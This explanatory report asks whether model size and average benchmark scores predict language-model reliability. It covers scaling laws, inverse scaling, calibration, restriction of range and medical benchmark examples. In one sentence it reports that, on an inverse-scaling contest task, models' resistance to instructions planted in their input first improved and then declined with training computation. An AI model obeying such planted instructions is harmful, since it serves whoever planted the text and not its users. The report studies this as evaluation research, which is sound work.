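# Do model size and benchmark accuracy predict how reliable a language model is?

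## What do parameter count, benchmark accuracy and reliability measure?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token at a time, choosing each token (a short word or part of a longer one) based on the text so far. Its developers start with a very large set of arbitrary numbers and adjust them until the program predicts a huge body of existing text well. They then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Hospitals, law firms and software companies now use these models for work where mistakes have consequences, and they have hundreds to choose from. Two figures make it easier to choose. One is the model's size, which is how many of those adjusted numbers it has, and the other is its average score on a standard test. Neither figure measures reliability directly, so its usefulness here depends on how well it predicts reliability.

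Regulators also use size to judge what a model can do. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a question-and-answer guide to the EU's AI law, quotes a passage from the law's preamble under which a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as able to perform a wide range of tasks competently. That threshold is low today, since models several times larger can run on a single office computer.

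### Parameters, total and active

A language model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns during training, and its parameter count is how many it has. The model turns text into lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies these by its weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. Parameter count does not measure the amount of data or computing power used in training.

A language model's weights store facts, among other things. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites earlier experiments that put their capacity at roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li's example of a stored fact is the founding year of a student hacking contest in China. A model can't work out that year by reasoning, so it must have stored it, and specifying one year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits. Better training can fit more reasoning and instruction-following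 skill into the same number of weights. Parameter count is therefore a fair measure of how much room a model has for facts, but a much looser measure of how well it reasons.

Parameter count can also refer to either total or active parameters. A dense model uses every weight to produce every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces many of its layers with sets of parallel blocks called experts. For each token, a small routing step scores the experts and runs only a few of them, alongside some shared experts that always run. The weights used for a token are the active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its own models, gives 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters for V4 Pro, so each token uses about 3% of the model's parameters. The smaller V4 Flash has 284 billion total and 13 billion active parameters.

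Active parameters largely determine the computation, and so the cost, of each token. Total parameters determine how much memory the machine needs, since any expert may be needed for the next token. Total parameters are also more closely related to knowledge. Among mixture-of-experts models, Li found that they accounted for 67% of the variation in scores on obscure facts, compared with 41% for active parameters. DeepSeek's own tests are consistent with this. V4 Flash did worse than V4 Pro on knowledge, which the company attributes to its smaller size, but came close on reasoning when it had a larger budget for reasoning before it answered.

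Which of two models is larger can depend on whether you count total or active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them on each token, while the dense Qwen 3.5 9B uses all 9 billion. The first model is nearly four times the size of the second by total parameters, but a third of its size by active parameters.

### Why the count is often unknown

Developers have not published parameter counts for most of the leading closed models (those that customers can use only through the developer's own service). OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size and the rest of its architecture, citing competition and safety.

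Disclosure in general has been getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items, one of which covers basic model properties. The average score fell from 58 points to 40 in a year. Part of that drop may come from changes to the index, since the team rewrote many of the items and added companies. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power behind its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the group.

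Outsiders can estimate a closed model's parameter count only roughly. One method infers it from the service's speed and price, but can be off by a factor of two or more because nobody outside knows the hardware or the profit margin. Li instead tested 93 models of known size on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, fitted a line relating score to size, and used it to estimate the size of closed models from their scores. His first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two researchers then reran his code for the post *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. They found that the scoring had rounded small models' negative marks up to zero, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both problems cut the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, a figure they didn't trust either. Li reran the analysis under other scoring rules, got estimates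 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion for the same model, and conceded that the method could not yet size closed models reliably. His revised paper gives ranges that run from about a third of each estimate to three times it.

European law requires developers to disclose some of this, but not to the public. The AI Act's *Annex XI* requires them to keep technical documentation on their general-purpose models. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* says this documentation includes the number of parameters and goes to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The European Commission's *Annex 12* also entitles companies that build products on a model to the number, but in practice they may get only a range. The standard form, in IBF Solutions' copy, *Model documentation form GPAI*, has one entry for the exact total and a separate one, for other recipients, with only a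 range. The top range is "more than 1 trillion", so the form gives buyers no detail about the size of the largest models.

### How a benchmark becomes one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an answer key, and benchmark accuracy is the share of those questions a model answers correctly. MedQA, a widely used benchmark, takes its questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Its test set has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and every question describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis or the next step in care.

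Here is an invented question in that style. A woman with a bacterial throat infection has had a severe reaction to penicillin. Which drug should she get? The options include a suitable antibiotic, an antiviral, which would do nothing for her infection, and amoxicillin, which is a penicillin and could kill her. The marking program compares the letter the model chose with the key, and gives one mark for a match and zero for anything else. The antiviral, the amoxicillin and a reply that she should see an allergist first would therefore all score zero.

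The score is the number of correct answers divided by the 1,273 questions on the test. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) ran fourteen current models on this test and three other medical ones. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus, both scored 94.66%, which means each got 68 questions wrong. The score doesn't show whether they missed the same 68 questions, or how many of the wrong answers would have hurt someone.

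Benchmark accuracy also doesn't show how the model got its correct answers. A model can reason through a question, pick the option that looks most likely, or recall the question from its training data, since these tests are widely available online. Developers could help by reporting how much their training data overlaps with the tests, but Wan and colleagues found no company that does so adequately.

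### What reliability adds

Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and cars have long treated reliability as more than a single average. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) surveyed practice in those industries for their Princeton study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, and found the same four concerns in all of them. The study then measures the corresponding properties in AI systems.

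- **Consistency** means getting the same result when the same input is run again. A kitchen scale that reads 500 grams and then 540 for the same bag of flour lacks it. Language models usually have some randomness in how they pick tokens, so the same question can get different answers on Monday and Tuesday. Consistency is not correctness: a scale that always reads 40 grams heavy is perfectly consistent.
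- **Robustness** means keeping the right result when the wording, format or conditions change but the task does not. A key card that fails whenever the reader is wet isn't robust. Neither is a customer-service model that can handle "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan".
- **Predictability** means that someone can tell in advance when a failure is likely. Suppose one bus is late every Friday, and another is late one working day in five with no pattern. Their punctuality is the same 80%, but only the first lets a passenger plan.
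- **Bounded severity** means that failures, when they come, stay tolerable. A lift that stops between floors has failed, and so has a lift that falls.

Rabanser and colleagues call the last of these safety and deliberately exclude it from their overall reliability score. An AI system that behaves well 99% of the time and fails catastrophically in the other 1% would still have an excellent average score. Aviation regulators therefore set a separate target for catastrophic errors of one per billion flight hours.

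Predictability depends a good deal on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. To measure calibration, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model gives a hundred answers with 90% confidence and 70 are right, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points.

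A model can be well calibrated without helping a user decide which answers to check. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer has no gap between its confidence and its accuracy, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Rabanser and colleagues separately measure discrimination, which is whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

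A model that can tell it is on weak ground can also decline to commit. This is abstention, and it covers rejecting all the options on offer, admitting uncertainty, and asking for help. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported, and passes the case to a human, that should count as a success. The usual benchmark counts it as a failure. With four options and no penalty for a wrong one, a blind guess is worth a quarter of a mark on average and "I don't know" is worth nothing, so the scoring favours the model that always guesses. (Abstention can be overdone, of course. A model that refuses everything makes no dangerous errors and is no use to anyone.)

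Pan and colleagues add that a claim of reliability means little without a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence gathered under those conditions. If the model, the instructions or the connected software changes, some of the evidence may no longer apply. On this view, a model is reliable only for a particular task under particular conditions. For example, evidence that it reliably drafts discharge letters from complete notes doesn't show how reliably it handles drug doses.

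### Three senses of "predicts"

The claim that size or benchmark accuracy predicts performance could mean that it does so across all models, that it does so within one model family, or that a model's overall score predicts its result on one task. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a design and training recipe and differ mainly in size. A measure can predict well in one sense and poorly in another, as some of Nananukul and Kejriwal's results show. For PubMedQA, in the last column, models answer yes, no or maybe to whether the summary of a published study supports a given conclusion.

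| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | MedQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | undisclosed | undisclosed | 94.7% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 94.4% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 94.0% | 77.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 92.0% | 77.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9 billion | 9 billion | 91.9% | 80.8% |
| MedGemma 4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 85.5% | 74.8% |
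| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 67.5% | 77.8% |

Across all models, size is a poor predictor of licensing exam scores. Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B are almost the same size, but their scores differ by 24 points, and they were released twenty months apart. Google's MedGemma 4B, which had medical training, outscores the Llama model with half the parameters. Size predicts scores on obscure facts much better, accounting for 91% of the variation in Li's results. But Li's models ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and over a range that wide, a line can fit very well and still be off by a factor of three for an individual model.

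Accuracy tracks size more closely within a model family than across families, though less closely than the average gain suggests. Nananukul and Kejriwal paired a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers, and the larger models scored 8.7 points higher on average across four tests. They attribute this gain to size, treating the training recipe as roughly constant. That assumption is doubtful for two pairs. Meta's pair compares Llama 3.1 with Llama 4, a later generation, and OpenAI's compares a small model from August 2025 with an undisclosed one from July 2026. Results also vary among the pairs that better isolate size. MedGemma gains 6.6 points between 4 and 27 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's two models, which differ more than fivefold in total size, are level on total correct answers across the four tests.

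An overall score can fail completely to predict which model does better on a particular task. On the licensing exam, DeepSeek V4 Pro leads Llama 3.1 8B by 27 points. On PubMedQA, the Llama model is nominally ahead, but given the margins of error the two are best treated as tied. A buyer who chose DeepSeek for its exam score, but wanted help sifting research abstracts, would have paid for an advantage that PubMedQA doesn't detect.

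Privacy law generally keeps patient records inside the institution, so clinical teams can often use only a model that runs on the hospital's own machines. In practice, this means a small model with open weights, which anyone may download and run. Using a large model on a company's servers requires a contract, payment for every query and sending patient data outside the hospital. Rural hospitals have the least money and the fewest specialists to call on, so they have the most to gain from a small model if it is good enough. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that for a team limited to small models, the choice among them matters more than the lack of a large one, since licensing exam scores spread over 26 points among their six smaller models and 6 points among their six larger ones. Their smaller group includes DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and is unlikely to run on a rural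 hospital's own machines, but the spread is still 24 points without it.

That comparison covers only exam accuracy. The hospital also needs to know whether the model will give the same advice if asked the same question twice, whether it can interpret a hurried doctor's shorthand, and whether it will flag cases it can't handle before anyone acts on its advice.

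## How well do size and average scores predict accuracy on a given task?

Accuracy is the easiest part of reliability to measure, and model size and average benchmark score both predict it well across a wide range of models. Larger models trained on more text predict text better, by amounts that follow a fairly simple formula, and a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Size and average score are much worse at predicting how accurate a model will be on a particular task, or which of a few good models will do best.

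### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to the resources used to train it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this error falls steadily as developers add parameters, training text or computing power, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The relationship is a power law, so each doubling of a resource multiplies the error by the same factor. Doubling the parameters or the text lowers the error by only a few percent, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

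The error in these laws is the loss, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 50%, 2.30 for 10%, and 0 for 100%. Researchers average these losses over a large body of text that they kept out of training.

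Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form of the law:

L(N, D) = a/N^α + b/D^β + e

L is the loss, N is the parameter count and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers find a, b, α and β by fitting the formula to real training runs. The last term, e, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue. If α were one third, doubling the parameters would cut the first term by about a fifth and leave the second unchanged. A huge model trained on too little text therefore gains little from its extra parameters.

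Training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens of training text, so a developer with a fixed computing budget can add parameters only by using less text. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a developer with ten times the budget should use about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on the same computing budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion, but with four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks, and also beat a model with 530 billion parameters, which shows that parameter count alone can rank models from different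 families wrongly.

Even forecasts of loss become less accurate the further they extrapolate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputed the precision of the fitted numbers in Hoffmann's formula, but not the advice to increase parameters and text together. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula's forecasts and found that their errors grew with the gap in computation between the small runs used to fit it and the large run being predicted.

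### From loss to task accuracy

Loss is an average over the tokens in all kinds of text, and most of those tokens have little to do with any one task. For example, a test passage might read "The patient is allergic to penicillin, so we avoided amoxicillin." A model can lower its loss on passages like this by getting better at predicting commas, common phrases and sentence structure, but only its prediction of the last word depends on knowing which drugs are penicillins.

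Loss and accuracy also don't always improve together. A multiple-choice answer is marked correct only if the right option has the highest probability. If the right option rises from 5% to 30% while a wrong one stays at 40%, the loss improves a lot but the answer is still marked wrong. The effect is larger on tasks with many steps. A model that gets each of ten independent steps right 80% of the time completes all ten in 11% of attempts, but at 95% per step it completes them in 60%. Steady progress on the steps can therefore look like a sudden jump on the task. Finer scoring smooths out some of these jumps, but *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that it doesn't remove all the irregularity.

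In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined results from an earlier project that had tested a range of models on 46 established tasks. Accuracy followed a curve simple enough to extend to larger models on 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, accuracy fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, was too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or jumped at some point.

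The shape of the curve also depended on details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate projects and highlighted three whose trends differed between the projects. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, accuracy moved up and down in one project and climbed smoothly in the other. The projects differed in small ways, such as how many answer options they gave the model. On one reading-comprehension task, measuring loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

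The 39% figure shouldn't be read as a success rate for today's models, because the second project's models had at most a billion parameters. Models that small often score near chance on hard tasks, which can look like no trend. Lourie and colleagues found one case where a trend was missing only because the models' losses were too similar. They also accept that better methods may fix some of the problem. But a developer who wants to extend a curve on a particular task still has to check that accuracy on that task follows one.

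Loss is still a better predictor of task results than parameter count. Models with the same loss tend to do equally well even if they differ in parameter count and amount of training text. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites work from 2025 in which this held across different model designs and even different tokenizers (the components that split text into tokens), as long as the training data stayed the same. Buyers can rarely use this, because they seldom know a commercial model's loss or training data.

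Adding parameters can't fix some errors. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) argues that every task has a ceiling set by the information in the prompt. The ceiling is I(X;Y)/H(Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone reads the prompt, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty the prompt removes. If four drugs are equally likely to be right, the uncertainty is two bits. If the patient's notes rule out two of them, they remove one bit, so the ceiling is one half. Adding the patient's allergy record could raise the ceiling, but using a larger model with the same notes could not. This is a mathematical argument about an idealised task, and it doesn't show how close any current model is to its ceiling.

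### Tasks on which larger models did worse

On some tasks, accuracy falls as models grow. Researchers call this inverse scaling, and in 2022 a group of them ran a contest to find examples. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the 11 winning tasks from 99 submissions. The organisers also ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that entrants couldn't tailor a task to the quirks of one family. Human checkers agreed with the answer keys on at least 98% of the examples they saw. (By a larger model, McKenzie and colleagues mean one trained with more computation, which could come from more parameters or more text.)

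Most of the tasks are easy for people. In one, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including a misspelling such as "prios" for "priors", and larger models more often corrected it. McKenzie and colleagues think larger models rely more on patterns from training and less on the prompt. That could matter if a user supplies new information that contradicts conventional wisdom. Other tasks contain an easier question that the model may answer instead. For example, one adds "not" to ordinary quiz questions, so the usual answer becomes wrong. In another, the model sees examples in which every good bet happened to win, then must judge whether a good bet that lost was worth taking.

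Many of these trends reversed when Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the same tasks to Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training computation of any model in the contest. With it included, only four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then recovered as models grew, and on one it rose throughout. Wei and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that small models can do neither the real task nor the easier one and so score near chance, medium-sized models do the easier one instead, and the largest can ignore it.

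Adding one solved example to the prompt also turned the four remaining declines into flat or U-shaped curves. When the example included reasoning and the model wrote out its own, accuracy on one logic task was close to 100% at every model size. But even where accuracy recovered, the largest PaLM model did no better than the smallest on several tasks, and the best model was still near chance on the questions with "not" added. On the contest's test of whether models ignore instructions planted in their input, performance instead improved at first and then declined as training computation grew.

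These experiments used models from 2022 or earlier, with a few later additions, and most had no training in following instructions. They are still useful as a warning against extending a trend, up or down, from small models to large ones. More recent evidence of inverse scaling is weaker than it looks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compared models of up to 10 billion parameters with models of 70 billion or more on 1,485 benchmark problems. The smaller models did better on 115 of them (7.7%), averaging 66% against the larger models' 42%. But the researchers chose those problems because the smaller models had done better on them, which exaggerates the gap, and some such problems would turn up by chance in any large test. Finding out how many of the 115 reflect a real advantage for smaller models would require testing a new set of models on the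 same problems.

### Why size predicts less across families and years

Within a model family, performance rises fairly predictably with training computation. Ruan and colleagues gathered scores for 77 models from 21 families and, where they could find the training figures, plotted general benchmark performance against the logarithm of training computation. Within each family, the points fell close to a straight line, and computation accounted for more than 90% of the variation. If a developer trains every model in a family on a similar amount of text, parameter count is roughly proportional to computation and should predict performance about as well. However, many families have only three to five models, and a line through so few points can fit well by luck.

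Each family has its own line, so the same computation yields different performance from different developers, which weakens any prediction across families. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which parameter count had a correlation of about 0.6 with a general measure of benchmark performance. Parameter count therefore accounts for about 36% of the variation in that measure (0.6 squared).

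The amount of training data explains part of the difference, as Chinchilla showed. The subject matter of the data also matters, and small models with medical training can beat much larger general ones on medical questions. Another reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, giving it some of the larger model's skill with far fewer parameters. Developers also now train models to work through a problem at length before answering, by rewarding them for correct solutions. This reasoning training can raise a model's scores without adding parameters.

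OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how much this later training can matter. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less computation to train than its predecessor, yet outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding. Until late 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much computation to teach a model to predict text as they did on the training that followed. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training let them cut the first stage roughly tenfold for the same performance, though the figure varies by benchmark. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of initial training and $2 million of later training would need $20 million and $2 million.

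However, a model that used less training computation isn't necessarily smaller, because it may have trained on fewer tokens instead. OpenAI hasn't published the parameter count of GPT-5 or GPT-4.5. Epoch AI believes GPT-5 is built on a smaller model, but it can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. Its estimate of training computation also covers only the final training run. With all the experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5.

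Li's work suggests that size predicts a model's factual knowledge better than it predicts coding or mathematical ability, across developers and years.

### One general factor behind most benchmark scores

There is better reason to predict a model's accuracy on a given task from its average score than from its size, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks ranked the models tested on both, and found a median correlation of 0.73. The correlation was nearly as strong for benchmarks in different subjects, such as coding and mathematics, as for benchmarks in the same subject.

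To find out how much of this pattern a single number can capture, researchers often use principal component analysis. It works as follows:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale every column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, so that no benchmark dominates because its scores vary more.
3. Find the set of weights, one per benchmark, that makes the weighted sum of scores vary as much as possible from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1. This weighted sum is the first component.
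4. Divide the variance of that sum (its standard deviation squared) by the number of benchmarks, which gives the share of all the variation that it accounts for.
5. Remove the first component from the table, and repeat the process on what is left.

Zhu did this for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. (A configuration is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort.) The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance in scores (9.53 out of 12). All the benchmarks correlated positively, so this component works much like an average of the scores. Researchers usually interpret it as general capability.

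Other studies have found a similar pattern. In Ruan and colleagues' data, the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied a related method, factor analysis, to 156 models and found that the first factor accounted for 75%, though its data came from the same company's leaderboard as Zhu's. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component accounted for only about half, using newer benchmarks and estimates for many missing scores.

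A large first component mostly just means that the benchmarks correlate. If every pair of K benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance would be (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. With 12 benchmarks and Zhu's average correlation of 0.79, that gives 81%, very close to Zhu's result. The analysis can't show whether the correlations come from one underlying ability or from developers working on everything at once.

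Benchmark scores can still help predict how well a model will do on a given task. Ruan and colleagues used ordinary benchmarks and results from weaker models to accurately predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that their method predicted results better than formulas based on computation or parameter count.

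Zhu ran a more direct test on four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as professional assignments, computer tasks and customer service. Zhu held out one of these at a time and predicted models' scores on it from other information:

| Information used for the prediction | Variation accounted for | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% | 0.74 |
| Average score on the other 11 benchmarks | 77% | 0.47 |
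| Three separate factors from those benchmarks | 81% | 0.43 |

An average score predicted accuracy on a given task much better than release date and scale did. Splitting the scores into three factors improved the predictions slightly, but that improvement disappeared with some of the statistical methods Zhu tried.

### What is left over for one task

The remaining 23% can matter a great deal to someone with one task in mind. If scores on that task have a standard deviation of ten points across models, a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations is about five points. For two models with the same average score and independent errors, a gap of six or seven points on the task would not be unusual, and their averages could not be used to predict which would score higher.

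Zhu's test probably overstates how well the average predicts accuracy, too. When Zhu held out one work-like benchmark, the other three were still among the 11 used to predict it. A hospital that wants help with discharge letters may have no similar benchmark to go on. All of Zhu's targets were benchmarks, so the study doesn't show how well the average predicts results in real work.

Some of the variation that general capability doesn't explain follows a pattern. When Epoch AI removed general capability from its data, the next component had high weights for agent tasks and negative weights for video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". The component was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding and agent work. Two models with the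 same overall score can have different strengths because their developers had different priorities.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so a model that improves on the benchmarks should also improve on a task nobody trained it for. In a "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and scores rise together because developers work to improve all of them. Benchmark tables look much the same in both worlds, but the difference matters to a buyer with an unusual task, because in a contingent world a high average may only show that the developer worked on the tasks included in it. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for, but outsiders don't know enough about the training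 data to be sure they have found one.

### Choosing among the leading models

Age predicts height very well among children between 4 and 16, but hardly at all among 10-year-olds. Statisticians call this restriction of range. When candidates have nearly the same value of the predictor, differences in their outcomes come mostly from other factors.

The correlation between two benchmarks can be much weaker among models with similar scores than across all models. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 across all models, and a buyer considers only models whose scores on the first benchmark are a quarter as spread out as in the full set. If the scatter around the trend stays the same, the correlation among those models falls to about 0.46. The first benchmark then accounts for 21% of the variation in the second, down from 81% across all models.

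Many published correlations cover a very wide range of models. Epoch AI warns that one of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two in the same order. A benchmark that covers only recent models can more easily rank them differently from other benchmarks.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tracked how the general factor changed over time. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, four common benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.90, and the first component accounted for 92% of the variation. Among models released from September 2024 onwards, the correlation fell to 0.43 and the share of variation to 64%. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models are becoming more specialised. But the later group had only four models, and leading models were already near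 the top of some of these tests, which restricts the range of scores and could produce the same drop without any specialisation.

Zhu adjusted every score for the model's release date. In a factor analysis, the general factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks then fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error on that drop includes zero. Even so, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor, so a leaderboard that mixes old and new models partly ranks them by age. Zhu recommends that buyers compare models released around the same time.

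*Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of conversations in European languages, ranked five models by their results and compared the order with four well-known rankings. Its order agreed with LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes, on eight of the ten possible pairs of models. It agreed with a graduate-level science test on seven pairs, a very hard exam on six, and BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, on five, the number expected by chance. Five models are too few to establish how well any of these rankings predicts multilingual conversation, but a buyer with a shortlist often has no more than five to compare.

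## How can a high average score hide a specific failure?

Suppose a hospital tests a language model on medical questions, 95% of them routine and 5% about drug interactions, in which one medicine makes another dangerous or ineffective. The developer then releases a new version, and the hospital runs the test again.

| | Share of the test | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 95% | 98% right | 99.5% right |
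| Drug interactions | 5% | 40% right | 30% right |
| Average | | 95.1% | 96.0% |

The average rises by almost a point, even though the new version gives more wrong answers about drug interactions. Routine questions dominate the result because there are 19 times as many of them. If w is the rare questions' share of the test, r is accuracy on the routine questions and s is accuracy on the rare ones, then:

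average = (1 − w)r + ws

When w is 5%, a one-point gain on routine questions offsets a 19-point loss on the rare ones, so we can infer very little about s from the average. A model that averages 95.1% could get anywhere from 2% to 100% of the interaction questions right, depending on its score on the routine ones.

Publishing a separate score for drug interactions would help, but only if the test has enough questions about them. On a test as long as MedQA, 5% is about 64 questions. With so few, a model with a true accuracy of 40% could easily score between 28% and 52%, so a real drop to 30% could be mistaken for chance variation.

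### Subgroups that nobody labelled

A developer can report a separate score only for a group that someone has identified. The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied unidentified groups in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020). Hidden stratification means that a category contains subgroups that the labels don't distinguish, and a model performs very differently on them.

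One example is a model that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It classifies images and doesn't produce text, but the statistics are the same. The model scored 0.87 overall, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score is the probability that the model rates a random X-ray with a collapsed lung as more suspicious than a random one without. Most of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model scored 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one, so it did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

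The dataset's labels recorded the collapsed lung but not the drain, so the researchers had to label the drains themselves. They suggest finding such subgroups by asking experts to list the important ones in advance, by searching a model's errors for patterns, or by using software to group similar cases. All of these methods can miss a subgroup. For example, scores on a medical benchmark that labels its questions by specialty could still hide a weakness with pregnant patients that runs through every specialty.

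### Trivial and dangerous errors

Benchmark accuracy counts every wrong answer equally, but weighing errors by harm can change which problem looks most urgent. Researchers at Stanford and Harvard gave 31 AI systems 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and 29 specialists rated the possible actions by how much they would help or harm the patient. Omissions, such as failing to order an essential blood test, made up 50.2% of all errors but 76.6% of severe ones, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 의사 못 믿겠네…심각한 오류 4건 중 3건이 '진단 누락'*. Counting errors without weighing their harm would make doing too much and doing too little look about equally serious.

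Combining scores in a different way may still hide a specific failure. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes an index that Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues calculate from models' scores in five areas of clinical reasoning. The index is the area of a five-sided shape, relative to the largest possible area. The models did well at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the conditions a doctor should consider along the way.

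On the usual chart of this kind, each score is a distance from the centre, and the relative area is the average product of neighbouring scores. A model with 80% in all five areas would get 0.64. A model with 100% in four areas and zero in the fifth would get 0.60. The index penalises uneven results, but a model that fails completely in one area scores only 0.04 lower than one with the same average and even scores.

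### Faulty answer keys

Mistakes in the answer key can hide mistakes by the model. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 50 of them. A model that answers every question correctly would score 95%. A second model would also score 95% if it got ten of the other 950 questions wrong but happened to match the wrong key on ten of the 50. When the leading models all score about 95% on such a test, researchers may blame the remaining errors on bad questions, treat the test as solved, and overlook real errors like the second model's.

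In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Joshua Vendrow and colleagues tested whether bad questions explained the errors that leading models still made on benchmarks. They revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove ambiguity and wrong answers, then tested a wide range of models on the revised versions. If bad questions had caused all the remaining errors, the best models should have scored 100%. Instead, leading models still failed on some simple tasks, including primary-school arithmetic word problems, and some models consistently struggled with particular kinds of question. Those models are more than a year old, so newer ones may well get the same questions right. But nobody could have identified these failures from the original scores, because they looked the same as errors in the answer key.

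### Gains and losses between versions

A new version of a model can improve on some questions and get worse on others. If the old version gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and the new one gets 910, the new version may have gained ten correct answers and lost none, or it may have gained 60 and lost 50. For a company that built a product around the old version's answers, the second case could mean 50 new faults.

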